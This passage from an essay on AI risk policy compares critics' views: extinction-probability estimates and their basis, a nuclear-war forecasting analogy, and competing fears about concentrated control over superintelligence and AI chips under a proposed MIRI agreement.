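The critics might choose differently even with the same evidence. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, that such numbers have no sound basis because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models.

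The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are also subjective. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, yet governments prepare for one. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore a danger because its probability is unknown, but it does not show how much freedom or economic growth a government should give up for protection against it.

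The critics also fear different concentrations of power. Scher and colleagues think that without a halt, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will permanently expand their control over what people may build and publish. Gomes wants several states to approve any decision to disable chips, so that no single government or company has that power. The MIRI agreement would begin with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, which already have most of the world's AI computing power.
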